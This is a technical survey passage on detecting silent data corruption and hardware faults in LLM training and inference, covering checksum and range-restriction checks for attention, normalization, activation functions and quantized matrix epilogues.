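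FlashAttention can be checked with less extra computation, because it already computes part of attention twice. To save memory, it discards the scores and weights after the forward pass and recomputes them in the backward pass. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a detection system for ByteDance's training clusters that uses such repetition. AEGIS stores a compact fingerprint of the first result and compares it with the second. It also has a separate algebraic check for attention and a mixed-precision checksum for matrix products. When one of those checks flags a possible error, AEGIS repeats the computation while the GPU would otherwise be idle and compares the results bit by bit.

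In 35 million GPU-hours, AEGIS identified 18 incidents of silent data corruption and 13 faulty GPUs, and it reduced performance by 0.86%. Other methods found only one more incident after its deployment. These results are much stronger evidence than tests with simulated bit flips, because the faults occurred in real hardware during real training. However, the incidents came from various computations, so the total does not measure how well the attention checks work by themselves.

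All the faulty GPUs had permanent defects, but none failed every time. When Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on one of them, only one run gave a different loss. Comparing two executions works well against such faults because the second is usually correct. But a trojan whose trigger depends only on the data could activate in both executions and produce matching results.

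The forward and backward passes are not fully independent either. FlashAttention's forward pass normally saves one number per row that combines the row's maximum and sum, and the backward pass reads this number instead of recomputing it. An error in it could therefore affect the attention weights in both passes.

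## Layer normalization and RMS normalization

The two normalization steps in a transformer layer bring each token's vector to a standard size, which keeps the numbers from growing or shrinking as they pass through dozens of layers. For a vector x with n elements, layer normalization computes

yᵢ = γᵢ(xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + βᵢ,

where μ is the mean of the elements and σ² is their variance. The model learns the scales γᵢ and shifts βᵢ in training and uses the same ones for every token. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. RMS normalization leaves out the mean and the shift:

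yᵢ = γᵢxᵢ / √(m + ε),

where m is the mean of the squared elements. *MIVE* (2026), an accelerator design, runs both operations and softmax on a single integer unit, so a permanent defect in that unit could affect all three.

An input checksum cannot predict the output of layer normalization or RMS normalization. The vectors [1, 2, 3, 4] and [2, 4, 6, 8] sum to 10 and 20, but their normalized outputs are the same apart from the tiny effect of ε.

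### Two sums that a correct output satisfies

Let zᵢ be the normalized value before the learned scale and shift. In layer normalization, the zᵢ sum to 0 because the operation subtracts the mean of the inputs. Their squares sum to nσ²/(σ² + ε), which is normally just below n. RMS normalization satisfies only the second relation, with the mean square m in place of the variance σ².

The vector [1, 2, 3, 4] has mean 2.5 and variance 1.25. Layer normalization gives [−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34]. These values sum to 0, and their squares sum to 4. RMS normalization gives [0.37, 0.73, 1.10, 1.46], whose squares also sum to 4.

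The squares of the normalized values can sum to much less than n even on healthy hardware. *Internal Flow Signatures for Self-Checking and Refinement in LLMs* (2026) derives the exact relations and shows that the lower limit on the sum depends on how small the variance can get relative to ε. If the variance equals ε, the sum is only n/2. A checker should therefore compare the sum with the full expression, including ε, rather than with n.

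The two tests are good at catching errors in values that the whole vector shares. A wrong mean shifts every element, so the sum is no longer 0, and a wrong square root changes the sum of squares. But neither test depends on the order of the elements, so any reordering of the output passes both, including [1.34, −0.45, 0.45, −1.34], where the smallest and largest elements are swapped. [1, 1, −1, −1] also passes, though it is not a reordering. With RMS normalization, an output with the sign of any element flipped passes too. So does the correct output for a different token, because the tests don't use the input.

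### A weighted checksum with two recomputed scalars

Published protection schemes mostly omit normalization. *Error Resilient Transformers* (Ma, Amarnath and Chatterjee, 2023) puts checksums on the fully connected layers and range checks on the activation outputs. A 2026 extension by Ma, Amarnath and colleagues compares recent schemes that protect attention, matrix products, stored parameters or activations, but lists none aimed at normalization. *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (2026) also targets linear layers. The usual fallback for operations like normalization is duplication.

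A cheaper-looking check follows from the formula, although it is a derivation here and not a tested scheme. Let r = 1/√(σ² + ε). Once μ and r are known, normalization only subtracts one constant and multiplies by others, so a checksum relation holds. For any set of check weights wᵢ,

Σwᵢyᵢ = r(Σwᵢγᵢxᵢ − μΣwᵢγᵢ) + Σwᵢβᵢ.

The sums Σwᵢγᵢ and Σwᵢβᵢ don't depend on the token, so a program can compute them once when it loads the model. For each token, the checker recomputes μ and r from the input (only r for RMS normalization) and forms the two weighted sums.

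With γᵢ = 1, βᵢ = 0 and weights 1, 2, 3 and 4, the right side for the example is 0.894 × (30 − 2.5 × 10) = 4.47. The weighted sum of the correct output is also 4.47. The table compares this check with the two sum tests and gives two predictions, one using the computation's own μ and r and the other using recomputed values.

| Error | Output | Sum | Sum of squares | Weighted sum | Prediction, shared μ and r | Prediction, recomputed μ and r |
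|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | [−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34] | 0 | 4 | 4.47 | 4.47 | 4.47 |
| First and last elements swapped | [1.34, −0.45, 0.45, −1.34] | 0 | 4 | −3.58 | 4.47 | 4.47 |
| r is twice its correct value | [−2.68, −0.89, 0.89, 2.68] | 0 | 16 | 8.94 | 8.94 | 4.47 |
| μ is 2 instead of 2.5 | [−0.89, 0, 0.89, 1.79] | 1.79 | 4.8 | 8.94 | 8.94 | 4.47 |
| +1, −2 and +1 added to the first three elements | [−0.34, −2.45, 1.45, 1.34] | 0 | 10 | 4.47 | 4.47 | 4.47 |

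If the checker reuses μ and r, the weighted check misses errors in them, but the sum tests catch those errors. If every element has the form r′(xᵢ − μ′), the sum is 0 only when μ′ is the true mean, and the sum of squares is correct only when r′ has the correct magnitude. The checker could therefore use the three tests without recomputing μ and r, as long as it also confirms that r′ is positive. Otherwise, a single flipped sign bit in r would negate the whole vector and pass all three tests.

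Some wrong outputs still satisfy all three tests, since they impose only three conditions on a vector that may have thousands of elements.

### Operations, memory reads and rounding

The saving over duplication is smaller than you would expect from the formula. Finding the mean takes one addition per element, and finding the mean of the squares takes a multiplication and an addition. In *SOLE* (2025), another accelerator design, the rest of layer normalization takes two multiplications and two additions, bringing the total to about seven operations per element. The check with recomputed scalars also takes about seven: three for μ and r, two for the weighted sum of the input and two for that of the output. It therefore lacks the large saving that matrix checksums offer.

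Checking normalization inside its own kernel adds little memory traffic, because the values are already on the chip and the only extra data are check weights shared by all tokens. A separate checking program would have to read the inputs and outputs again. For 4,096 elements in BF16, normalization reads 8 kilobytes and writes 8, so the separate program would read another 16. This could roughly double the running time, because normalization spends most of its time on memory access.

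The normalization check could be combined with the checksum for the next matrix product. If the weight matrix is B, the checksum predicts the sum of each output row from Σbᵢyᵢ, where bᵢ is the sum of row i of B. Setting wᵢ = bᵢ gives the same prediction directly from x, so one comparison would cover both the normalized elements and the matrix product. The extra work would then be mainly the three operations per element for μ and r. However, positive and negative weights in row i of B can cancel, leaving bᵢ close to zero. The check is then barely sensitive to an error in yᵢ, even though that element may strongly affect individual outputs.

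Rounding makes all these comparisons approximate. The plain sum needs an absolute tolerance, because a relative one is meaningless when the correct value is 0. For 4,096 normally distributed elements, rounding to BF16 typically moves the sum by about 0.1. *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (2025) derives a bound on the mean's rounding error that grows with the input's root mean square, so the tolerance for the mean should depend on the input.

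The method of computing the variance also matters. *HAAN* (2025) and *HFRWKV* (2026), both accelerator designs, subtract the squared mean from the mean of the squares, which lets them accumulate both sums together. If the elements lie near 100 and have a variance of 0.01, the hardware subtracts 10,000 from 10,000.01. Neighboring 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are about 0.001 apart, so the variance could be off by several percent. A checker that first subtracts the mean from each element would then get a different answer even if the hardware is healthy. The problem disappears when the mean is small compared with the spread.

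Some accelerators approximate normalization on purpose. SOLE compresses its inputs to 4 bits before squaring them, and *Hardware-Efficient Softmax and Layer Normalization with Guaranteed Normalization for Edge Devices* (2026) classifies two earlier designs as not guaranteeing normalized outputs. A checker for such chips has to reproduce the approximation or allow a larger mismatch.

A fused kernel may apply γ and β and round the result before writing anything to memory, so a program outside the kernel cannot read z. To run the two sum tests, that program would have to subtract β and divide by γ, which magnifies rounding error where γ is small and fails where γ is zero. The weighted relation avoids this step because it already includes γ and β. If the weighted check runs inside the kernel, it can use the unrounded values, but an error in loading x can then affect both sides of the relation.

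### Batch normalization at inference

Many image-recognition networks use batch normalization instead. During training, batch normalization standardizes each feature with the mean and variance of the current batch, then applies a learned scale and shift (*Normalization Layers* chapter, Dive into Deep Learning). At inference, networks normally use a fixed mean and variance saved from training.

With those values fixed, the whole operation can disappear into the convolution before it, which is linear. If the convolution computes Wa + b for input a, and s = γ/√(σ² + ε), then batch normalization gives

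s(Wa + b − μ) + β = (sW)a + s(b − μ) + β.

The right side is another convolution, with weights sW and a new bias. For W = 2, b = 1, μ = 3, γ = 4, β = 5, a standard deviation of 2 and a negligible ε, s is 2, the new weight is 4 and the new bias is 1. Both sides give 13 for an input of 3.

A checksum on the combined convolution therefore covers batch normalization without extra computation. It does not cover the one-time calculation of the new weights, because it assumes those weights are correct. This method also does not work during training, when μ and σ change with every batch. Layer normalization cannot be folded into the weights even at inference, because each token has its own μ and σ.

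### How normalization spreads an earlier error

Every check on normalization can pass even when the input is already wrong. Suppose a fault in an earlier matrix product turns [1, 2, 3, 4] into [1, 2, 3, 100]. Layer normalization correctly returns [−0.60, −0.58, −0.55, 1.73] for this input. The first three inputs were right, but their outputs are now nearly identical. The outputs still sum to 0, and their squares still sum to 4.

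Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReaLM*, found evidence of this effect in two language models, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-2-7B. They ran the matrix products on 8-bit integers and injected bit flips into the 32-bit integer results. When they flipped bit 30, one of the most significant, the output projection of attention and the last projection of the feed-forward part were much more sensitive than the rest. Both feed a normalization after the residual addition.

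They attribute the sensitivity to the distribution of values in the vectors. Most elements are close to zero and a few are very large, so those few mostly determine the standard deviation. A large error has the same effect as another outlier. In their illustration, a single error raised the standard deviation from 2.83 to 6.30, which shrinks the contribution of every other element to about 45% of its correct size. The residual addition also carries the wrong value forward to the normalizations in later layers.

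This difference limits how far a matrix check can be relaxed. Xie and colleagues save energy by lowering the chip's voltage and repeating a matrix product only when its checksums indicate enough harmful errors. Compared with existing methods, this saved 35.83% of the energy for the value projection in OPT-1.3B, but only 3.38% for the output projection and 3.14% for the last feed-forward projection, because even a few large errors in those two require a repeat. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) points out that these thresholds prevent unnecessary repeats, not false alarms, since integer checksums are exact.

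The experiments don't isolate normalization as the cause. Xie and colleagues didn't inject faults into it, and the components they compared differ in other ways. For example, the output projection produces floating-point values, while the key projection's results are converted back to 8 bits, which caps the size of an error. Ma and colleagues got a different ranking in an image-recognition transformer that ran in 32-bit floating point: errors in the value projection did the most damage, while errors in the output projection and the last feed-forward projection did little. The 8-bit limit may explain part of the pattern in *ReaLM*.

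*Not All Errors Are Equal* also found the last feed-forward projection to be the most error-prone, with accuracy on a reading test falling from 82–85% to 72–77% across three models. It offers a different explanation, that the projection concentrates errors by reducing the number of elements. But its tool flips a bit in the projection's output, after that reduction. The residual addition and the next normalization are the first steps to process the error, so the result fits Xie and colleagues' explanation at least as well. The models were only moderately resilient to flips in the output of normalization itself.

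Normalization looks much safer in tests with less selective faults. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) injected random bit flips into the instructions of an NVIDIA A100 running six small language models. When a normalization's output was wrong, the model's final output was generally wrong in less than 2% of cases, compared with about 3% to 6% for attention and the feed-forward part. The measure counts every deviation, however small, which probably explains much of the gap with *ReaLM*. In a separate test, flips in the low-order bits silently changed the output in less than 1% of runs, while flips in bit 30 did so in up to 24.2%.

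A trojan could change the single number r to rescale a token's entire vector by any chosen amount, and the checksum on the next matrix product would still pass. The sum-of-squares test would detect the change unless it stayed within the tolerance.

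## Activation functions

Normalization multiplies every element of a token's vector by one shared factor, apart from the learned scales, and a check can use that factor. An activation function gives each element a factor of its own. ReLU multiplies by 0 or 1, depending on the sign of the input. Transformers mostly use two smoother functions:

SiLU(x) = x × σ(x), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

GELU(x) = x × Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal random number is less than x

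Both are close to x for large positive inputs and close to 0 for large negative ones. As with ReLU, the sum of the inputs does not determine the sum of the outputs. The inputs [2, 0] and [1, 1] both sum to 2, but their SiLU outputs sum to 1.76 and 1.46. A weighted sum of the inputs would equal the sum of the SiLU outputs if the weights were the factors σ(x), but computing those factors is most of the computation in SiLU.

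### How hardware computes them

ReLU needs only a comparison with zero, which in floating point means reading the sign bit. SiLU needs an exponential, an addition, a reciprocal and a multiplication. GPUs compute exponentials and reciprocals in special function units, which typically look up a few coefficients in a small table and use them to evaluate a short polynomial. Softmax uses the same units, so a defect in one of them could affect both SiLU and softmax.

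Software can instead evaluate a longer polynomial on the ordinary arithmetic units, as Hu did to speed up training. Chips that work on 8-bit integers can more simply look up each output in a table, since an 8-bit input has only 256 possible values.

### Recomputing each element

The obvious check is to compute each element twice. For softmax's exponentials, Dai and colleagues describe a conventional version that repeats the calculation until two consecutive results differ by less than a tolerance, then uses their average. The same loop would work for any elementwise function. It misses a defect that returns the same wrong value each time, as does any repetition on the same hardware. Storing both sets of results for comparison also takes up registers that a fused kernel needs for other data.

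Large training runs often use activation checkpointing, which discards and recomputes other forward-pass results as FlashAttention does. *SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues) uses this recomputation as the second run of a duplication check. The check can cover only the operations that the training program recomputes.

All three activation functions also satisfy an identity that allows a check without repeating the same calculation:

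f(x) − f(−x) = x.

SiLU satisfies f(x) − f(−x) = x. For example, f(1) is 0.73 and f(−1) is −0.27. Summed over a tensor, the right side is the sum of the inputs, which the checksum of the previous matrix product already predicts. This check is derived from the formulas and has not been tested. It takes as many evaluations as duplication, but the two evaluations have different inputs, so a defect that affects only one input value no longer affects both.

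The advantage disappears if the hardware uses the symmetry σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x) to halve its table. Suppose the entry for σ(1) is 0.9 instead of 0.73. The hardware then returns 0.9 for f(1) and −0.1 for f(−1). Both values are computed from the same table entry, so the error cancels in their difference, which is still 1.

### The sign mask of ReLU

ReLU becomes linear once the signs of its inputs are known. Let the mask mᵢ be 1 where the input xᵢ is positive and 0 elsewhere. Then yᵢ = mᵢxᵢ, and for any check weights wᵢ,

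Σwᵢyᵢ = Σwᵢmᵢxᵢ.

For the inputs [3, −1, 2], the mask is [1, 0, 1]. With all weights equal to 1, the output sum and the checker's prediction are both 5. If a fault lets the −1 through, the output sum becomes 4. A checker that reads the mask from the sign bits of the inputs still predicts 5 and detects the error, but one that reuses the faulty mask [1, 1, 1] also predicts 4 and misses it.

Reading every sign and adding up the selected inputs takes at least as much arithmetic as running ReLU again, so the mask by itself saves no arithmetic. The mask helps when the checker uses weights chosen as in the combined normalization check, because one comparison then covers both ReLU and the next matrix product. In training, the backward pass multiplies the gradients by the same mask, so checking a saved mask protects both passes.

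SiLU and GELU have no equivalent shortcut. Their factors vary continuously between 0 and 1, and one bit per element cannot describe them.

### Testing tables and function units

A lookup table's contents don't depend on the model's data, so a program can check them separately. It can read all 256 entries of an 8-bit table and compare them with a stored copy or a checksum. This finds a corrupted entry but not a fault in the circuit that selects entries, which can return the entry for a different input.

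Running the function on every possible input tests the selection circuit too. BF16 has 65,536 bit patterns, so a unit that produces one result per cycle at 1.5 GHz would finish in about 44 microseconds. Testing all 32-bit patterns would take about three seconds. A GPU has many such units, and the test program must ensure that each one receives every input.

Even an exhaustive test shows only that the unit worked when it was tested. It can miss a defect that appears only at a certain temperature or voltage, or after a certain sequence of operations. It can also miss intermittent defects like those in ByteDance's GPUs, or a trojan whose trigger has not fired. Lookup arguments, which are cryptographic proofs that every input-output pair used appears in a fixed table, avoid this problem but require far more computation.

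### Range restriction in image networks

An approach with much lower overhead allows some wrong outputs but limits the size of their errors. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020), in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, introduced a tool called Ranger that does this automatically. It runs the network on a sample of training data, records the largest and smallest output of each activation function, and then replaces any value outside those limits with the nearest limit. Twenty percent of the training data was enough to find the limits for all eight networks in their tests.

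Limiting only the outputs of activation functions can let large errors through. Chen and colleagues describe two ReLUs with upper limits of 10 and 1,000, separated by a pooling step (which picks the largest of several values) and a convolution. A fault in the pooling step changes a 2 to 1,026, the convolution copies it to many outputs, and the second ReLU only reduces them to 1,000. Pooling cannot produce a value larger than its inputs, so Ranger also applies the first ReLU's limit of 10 to the pooling output. It does the same for reshaping and concatenation.

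Chen and colleagues flipped one random bit in the output of a randomly chosen operation and counted how often the network's answer changed. They assumed at most one transient fault per run, in the processor's arithmetic path and not in memory. Limiting values to a range reduced the rate of changed answers from 14.92% to 0.44% in six image classifiers. In one model that steers a car, the rate fell from 24.98% to 0.49%, but in another steering model it fell only from 20.42% to 7.35%. They attribute the weaker result to an arctangent near the second steering model's output, which turns small errors into large changes of angle. The tests left out the last layer, where limiting values to a range doesn't help.

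The limits did not reduce accuracy when there were no faults. For one large network, values exceeded them in only 5 of 50,000 cases. Chen and colleagues put the overhead at 0.53% of arithmetic operations. Average running time on a GPU rose by 2.4%, from 9.41 to 9.64 milliseconds.

In *FitAct*, Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues (2021) flipped bits in the stored parameters instead, at rates from 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵, and Ranger performed much worse. At 3 × 10⁻⁶, a network with 30 megabytes of parameters has about 720 wrong bits at once, whereas Chen and colleagues' main tests had one. Ranger gave almost no protection at that rate. Ghavami and colleagues blame the replacement value, because an activation cut to a large upper limit is still large and affects later layers.

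FitAct sets out-of-range values to zero and gives every neuron its own limit. Neurons in the same layer have very different maxima, so a single limit for the layer is too loose for most of them. A short extra training phase lowers the limits by adding a penalty proportional to the average of their squares. Training needs a function with a usable slope, so FitAct replaces the sudden drop to zero with a steep but smooth one. The formula as printed,

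max(0, x − x/(1 + exp(k(x − λ)))),

has the intended shape only if k is negative. With a positive k, it removes values below the limit λ and keeps those above it.

At a fault rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, FitAct kept the image classifiers ResNet50 and VGG16 at 84.81% and 90.28% accuracy, compared with 95.03% and 93.57% without faults. Clip-Act, an earlier method that also sets values to zero but uses one limit per layer, reached 52.47% and 61.63%. FitAct increased inference time by 4.5% to 11.1% and memory use by up to 5.4%.

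A third way to handle out-of-range values is to rescale them. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes a method that maps large values linearly back into the permitted range, which keeps the differences between them that would be lost if they were all cut to the same limit. Keeping these differences matters more for a wrong weight than for a single wrong activation, because a wrong weight can push many outputs out of range together.

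### Errors inside the range

Range checks work well against random bit flips because the most damaging flips also produce the most extreme values. Consider a ReLU output of 2 in a layer with limits of 0 and 10, stored as a 32-bit fixed-point number with 16 fractional bits. Flipping the sign bit or any of the 11 highest integer bits takes the value out of range. Ranger would reduce the largest resulting value, 16,386, to 10. The check misses the other 20 flips because they keep the value within the limits, but none changes it by more than 8.

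The check therefore limits the size of an error, and neural networks can often tolerate a single error of that size. But it accepts any value between 0 and 10, whether or not the value is correct. It would never detect a defective unit that returned 7 whenever the answer was 2, or a trojan that kept its outputs within the limits, and a trojan could change many outputs at once. The low failure rates in Chen and colleagues' tests depend on the error being random and isolated.

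A check that also reads the input can use tighter limits. For a positive input x, the outputs of SiLU and GELU lie between x/2 and x, and for a negative x they lie between x/2 and 0. For an input of 2, this check would reject an output of 7 but accept 1.2, although SiLU should return 1.76.

### Newer results on transformers

Transformer activations include a few very large values, which make layer-wide limits less useful. Limits wide enough to allow these values can miss large errors in the many values near zero. Language models also have many layers that could need limits, and profiling them on training data takes time.

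*FT2* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) addresses both drawbacks. It protects only the layers identified as critical, and it sets the limits from the values that appear while the model generates its first token. Across seven language models, three datasets and three fault models, this reduced the rate of silent corruption by 92.92% on average and added 3.42% overhead. With that reduction, if 5% of faults corrupted the output without protection, about 0.35% would still do so with it. A fault during the first token could widen the limits used for the rest of the text.

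The correction is approximate here too. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a fault changes a 1 to a 9, which is outside the profiled range, and the check replaces the 9 with 0.

*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to memory. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a BF16 number can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, while flipping one fraction bit changes a number by at most half its size. When the researchers flipped only the highest exponent bit in Llama-3.2-1B, with an average of 1.5 errors per trial, accuracy on a four-way multiple-choice test fell to nearly random guessing in 10 of 100 trials.

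RangeGuard assigns each value to a numbered range when the chip writes it to memory, and stores error-correcting bits for the range numbers instead of for the values. When the chip reads the values back, it recomputes the range numbers and corrects any that have changed. It then replaces each affected value with a typical one for the original range. In one example, the ranges are below 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8, and 8 or more. If 3.1 becomes 10³⁰, the chip returns 2. It misses a change from 3.1 to 3.9 because both values are in the same range. The hardware version reads only the exponent, so it also misses a flipped sign.

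Ko and colleagues injected a mix of single-bit and clustered memory faults into weights and activations. Unprotected Llama models lost accuracy sharply at a bit error rate of around 10⁻¹⁰. With RangeGuard, Llama-3.1-8B stayed near its normal accuracy up to 10⁻⁷ and Llama-3.2-1B up to 10⁻⁶. The scheme fits in the 16 error-correcting bits that GPU memory already provides for every 32 bytes. It reduced GPU performance by 0.008% in simulations that ran general GPU programs, not neural networks.

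These results don't apply to a faulty activation unit. RangeGuard computes the range number from the value it receives, so if the unit returns 10³⁰, the chip stores 10³⁰ with a matching range number. Ranger and FT2 would at least reduce that value.

### Using activation functions to decide which bits to protect

Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAVE*, use activation functions as a reason to protect fewer bits. If the input to ReLU is −9, flipping any bit except the sign leaves the output at 0. Their system, designed for the GPUs in cars, drones and satellites, divides the bits of each value into three groups:

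- *Robust* bits have almost no effect on the result. A bit in the fraction counts as robust if flipping it changes the value by less than 10⁻⁵, and so do the 31 non-sign bits of a negative 32-bit input to ReLU.
- *Ranging* bits are the same for every value the layer can produce, so a flip takes the value out of range.
- *Vulnerable* bits are all the others.

SAVE finds the groups before deployment by calculating the possible range of each layer's output from the limits on the model's input. In one example, a linear step followed by SiLU can only produce values between 0.1405 and 0.4926. All 32-bit numbers in that range share their first eight bits, so a range check catches a flip in any of them. But flipping the lowest exponent bit of 0.3 gives 0.15, which is also in range, so that bit is vulnerable.

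SAVE puts the data with the most vulnerable bits into a small memory area (6 megabytes in the tests) that it assumes is free of errors. The model's weights stay in ordinary memory, and SAVE compares them with a copy held by the main processor (CPU). For other data in ordinary memory, the GPU runs range checks and the CPU recomputes multiplications and divisions with short integers, leaving out the robust bits. This happens while the GPU works on the next layer. If a check fails, SAVE restarts from the faulty layer.

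The system added 8% to running time on average, and 10% to 15% for an image transformer in smaller number formats. It also used 20% more CPU capacity. Accuracy held up with up to 4,096 flipped bits, while three consecutive flips reduced the unprotected models' accuracy to below 5%. Zheng and colleagues also flipped each of the 374 million weight bits of a small image network, one at a time. SAVE had labeled 76.5% of them robust, and none of those labels was wrong. Activation functions help less where normalization follows. Only 55% of bits in normalization outputs were robust, compared with 90% in the matrix products of an image transformer.

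SAVE's fault model covers only bit flips in GPU memory. Zheng and colleagues assume that registers and caches work correctly, and SAVE does not verify values in the reliable memory area. If a faulty activation unit writes a wrong result there, SAVE does not check it.

### Faulty function units in real machines

Most of these tests simulate faults, but real processors do have defects outside their matrix circuits.

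The best-known case comes from Facebook, now Meta. Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, traced missing files in a data-processing system to one core of one CPU. The system used a power function to calculate file sizes. The core calculated 1.1⁵² correctly but gave the integer part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, so the program treated the file as empty and skipped it.

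Range checks are not enough. That core also returned 32,809 for the integer part of 1.1¹⁰⁷, which should be 26,854. No reasonable limit on the output would catch this 22% error, but recomputing the value on another core would have exposed it.

That defect was in a CPU. It shows that function units can fail this way, but not how often they do in AI accelerators. ByteDance's AEGIS results don't give that rate either, because they combine incidents from various computations.

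Memory errors are better documented. Ko and colleagues cite a 54-day training run by Meta on 16,384 H100 GPUs, in which uncorrectable memory errors interrupted the job 72 times, or once every 18 hours. The hardware detected these errors and the job stopped, so they were not silent. A special function unit normally has no equivalent of the memory's error-correcting bits, so a wrong exponential can enter the next matrix product undetected.

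## Quantization, rescaling and fused output steps

In most inference programs, the activation function runs in the same kernel as the matrix product before it. The kernel applies a few short steps, called the epilogue, to each result while it is still on the chip, then writes it to memory. On hardware that computes with small integers, the epilogue also rounds and clips each result to turn it back into a small integer, and neither rounding nor clipping preserves sums.

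### From accumulator to output

Quantization replaces real numbers with small integers. *Efficient Soft-Error Detection for Low-precision Deep Learning Recommendation Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual linear form, x ≈ αq + β, where x is the real number, q is an 8-bit integer, α is the scale (the size of one step) and β is an offset. With α = 0.02 and β = −2, the integers 0 to 255 cover the range from −2 to 3.1, and 0.5 becomes 125. Many systems set β to zero.

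The matrix circuits multiply the 8-bit integers and add the products in 32-bit accumulators. The table shows three accumulator values passing through an epilogue with a bias of 100, a ReLU and a scale of 0.02.

| Step | Values | Sum | Can a checker predict the sum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulators | 1,270, −480, 9,020 | 9,810 | Yes, exactly, from the matrix checksums |
| Add the bias | 1,370, −380, 9,120 | 10,110 | Yes, by adding 3 × 100 |
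| ReLU | 1,370, 0, 9,120 | 10,490 | Only with the sign of each value |
| Multiply by the scale | 27.4, 0, 182.4 | 209.8 | Yes, given the sum after ReLU and the right scale |
| Round | 27, 0, 182 | 209 | Only to within 1.5 |
| Clip to at most 127 | 27, 0, 127 | 154 | Only with the values that exceed 127 |

The order of the output steps varies. *Making Convolutions Resilient via Algorithm-Based Error Detection Techniques* (Hari, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) describes NVIDIA kernels that apply the scale first, then the bias, the activation and the clipping. A smooth activation function such as SiLU needs the scaled value as its input, so the scale has to come before it.

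The checksum is exact on the integer accumulators as long as the sums don't overflow. The product of two 8-bit integers fits in 16 bits. Summing 4,096 such products takes 12 more bits, and summing 4,096 of the resulting outputs takes another 12. The total is 40 bits, so a 64-bit checksum won't overflow.

If β is not zero, the epilogue also adds correction terms. Some apply to a whole row or column of outputs, so an error in one of these terms shifts every output in that row or column. A check on the accumulators misses this error because the kernel adds the corrections afterwards.

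### What a sum can verify after rounding

Suppose a kernel adds up 4,096 scaled and clipped values just before rounding, then adds up the 4,096 integers it writes out. Each rounding can move a value by up to half a step, so the two sums can differ by up to 2,048 steps even when nothing is wrong. A check with that tolerance is nearly useless, because it could still pass if seven outputs were each wrong by 255 steps, the most an 8-bit number allows.

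Most of the rounding error usually cancels. If the errors are independent and spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, the sum of 4,096 of them has a standard deviation of √(4,096/12), or about 18 steps. A tolerance of four standard deviations, 74 steps, would raise a false alarm about once in 16,000 checks, or once every four products of 4,096 rows if each row is checked once. Flipping any of the six lowest bits of one output changes it by at most 32 steps, which would almost always go undetected. A change of 64 would go undetected about 70% of the time, and a change of 128 almost never.

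The tighter tolerance also catches a rounding circuit that always rounds up, since that shifts the sum by about 2,048. But the tolerance depends on the independence assumption, which fails when many values are identical.

A kernel that has the values before and after rounding can test whether each integer lies within half a step of the clipped value it came from. This takes about as much work as comparing sums, and errors in different outputs can't cancel. The test is derived here, not taken from a published scheme. It verifies only the rounding, so it would miss a wrong bias, activation or scale, because that error would already be in the value before rounding.

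Floating-point networks have the same difficulty when they round to 16 bits. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) reports that a matrix checksum run in BF16 raised several false alarms on healthy machines, so the experiment used 32-bit arithmetic for the check instead. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) points out that a flip in the lowest bits can leave an error smaller than the rounding bound, which no verifier can distinguish from rounding, whatever its tolerance.

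Real faults may also cause smaller errors than test faults do. A fault early in a long accumulation changes a partial sum that is still small, so the resulting error can be small too. In the experiments in *Sketching the Error, Not the Product*, the smallest such errors were 2% to 9% of a typical output. A recovery method tuned for errors as large as a typical output repaired every fault injected into finished results, but only 55% (BF16) and 49% (FP16) of those injected during the accumulation.

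Some designers widen the tolerance on purpose. *ApproxABFT* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2023) repairs a matrix product in an image transformer only when its total is off by more than a chosen threshold, and sets suspect elements to zero when it can't recover the correct values. Compared with an ordinary checksum scheme under random bit flips, this reduced computing overhead by 26% to 82% and improved accuracy. The wider tolerance is a sensible trade for random faults, but it lets an attacker make larger changes without triggering a repair.

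### Checks that stop at the accumulator

Hari and colleagues put their check between the convolution and the epilogue, where the numbers are still exact integers. They sum the filters (the convolution's weights) in advance and sum the matching parts of the input at run time. The dot product of these two checksums must equal the sum of all the accumulators.

Splitting a fused kernel so that a separate program could read the accumulators would mean writing them out as 32-bit numbers, four times as much data as the 8-bit outputs. The fused check instead sums the accumulators just before the epilogue and writes out one extra 64-bit number.

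The estimated overhead was 6% to 23% for three image networks on an embedded GPU. The researchers could not change the kernels in NVIDIA's closed-source convolution library, so they timed the extra work in separate kernels and added it to the time of the fused convolution.

The evidence also includes tests on GPUs exposed to particle beams, which makes it stronger than simulated bit flips alone. In these tests, the check with both checksums detected every corrupted convolution output. A simpler version with only a filter checksum missed some when the on-chip memory had no error correction, apparently because a corrupted input changed both the output and the prediction it was checked against. The beam tests did not include the epilogue, so they provide no evidence about errors there.

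Hari and colleagues propose duplicating the epilogue. All the operations outside the convolutions and fully connected layers made up less than 1.4% of the arithmetic in two of the networks. A second fused design would run the epilogue twice and use one result to compute the input checksum for the next convolution. If the stored output were wrong, the next layer's check would fail. The 6% to 23% overhead doesn't include this second run.

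Li and colleagues put their check in the same place in recommendation models at Facebook. They explain that it can't come after the conversion to 8 bits because rounding isn't linear. For example, 0.4 rounds to 0, but 0.4 + 0.4 rounds to 1. They left the conversion unchecked because it takes only about 2% of the running time for large matrices and 5% for small ones.

Their checksum keeps only the remainder after division by 127, so it fits in 8 bits and can go through the same fast circuits as the weights. The overhead was below 20% for all 28 matrix shapes they tested and below 10% for 17 of them. The checksum raised no false alarms in 2,800 runs without faults.

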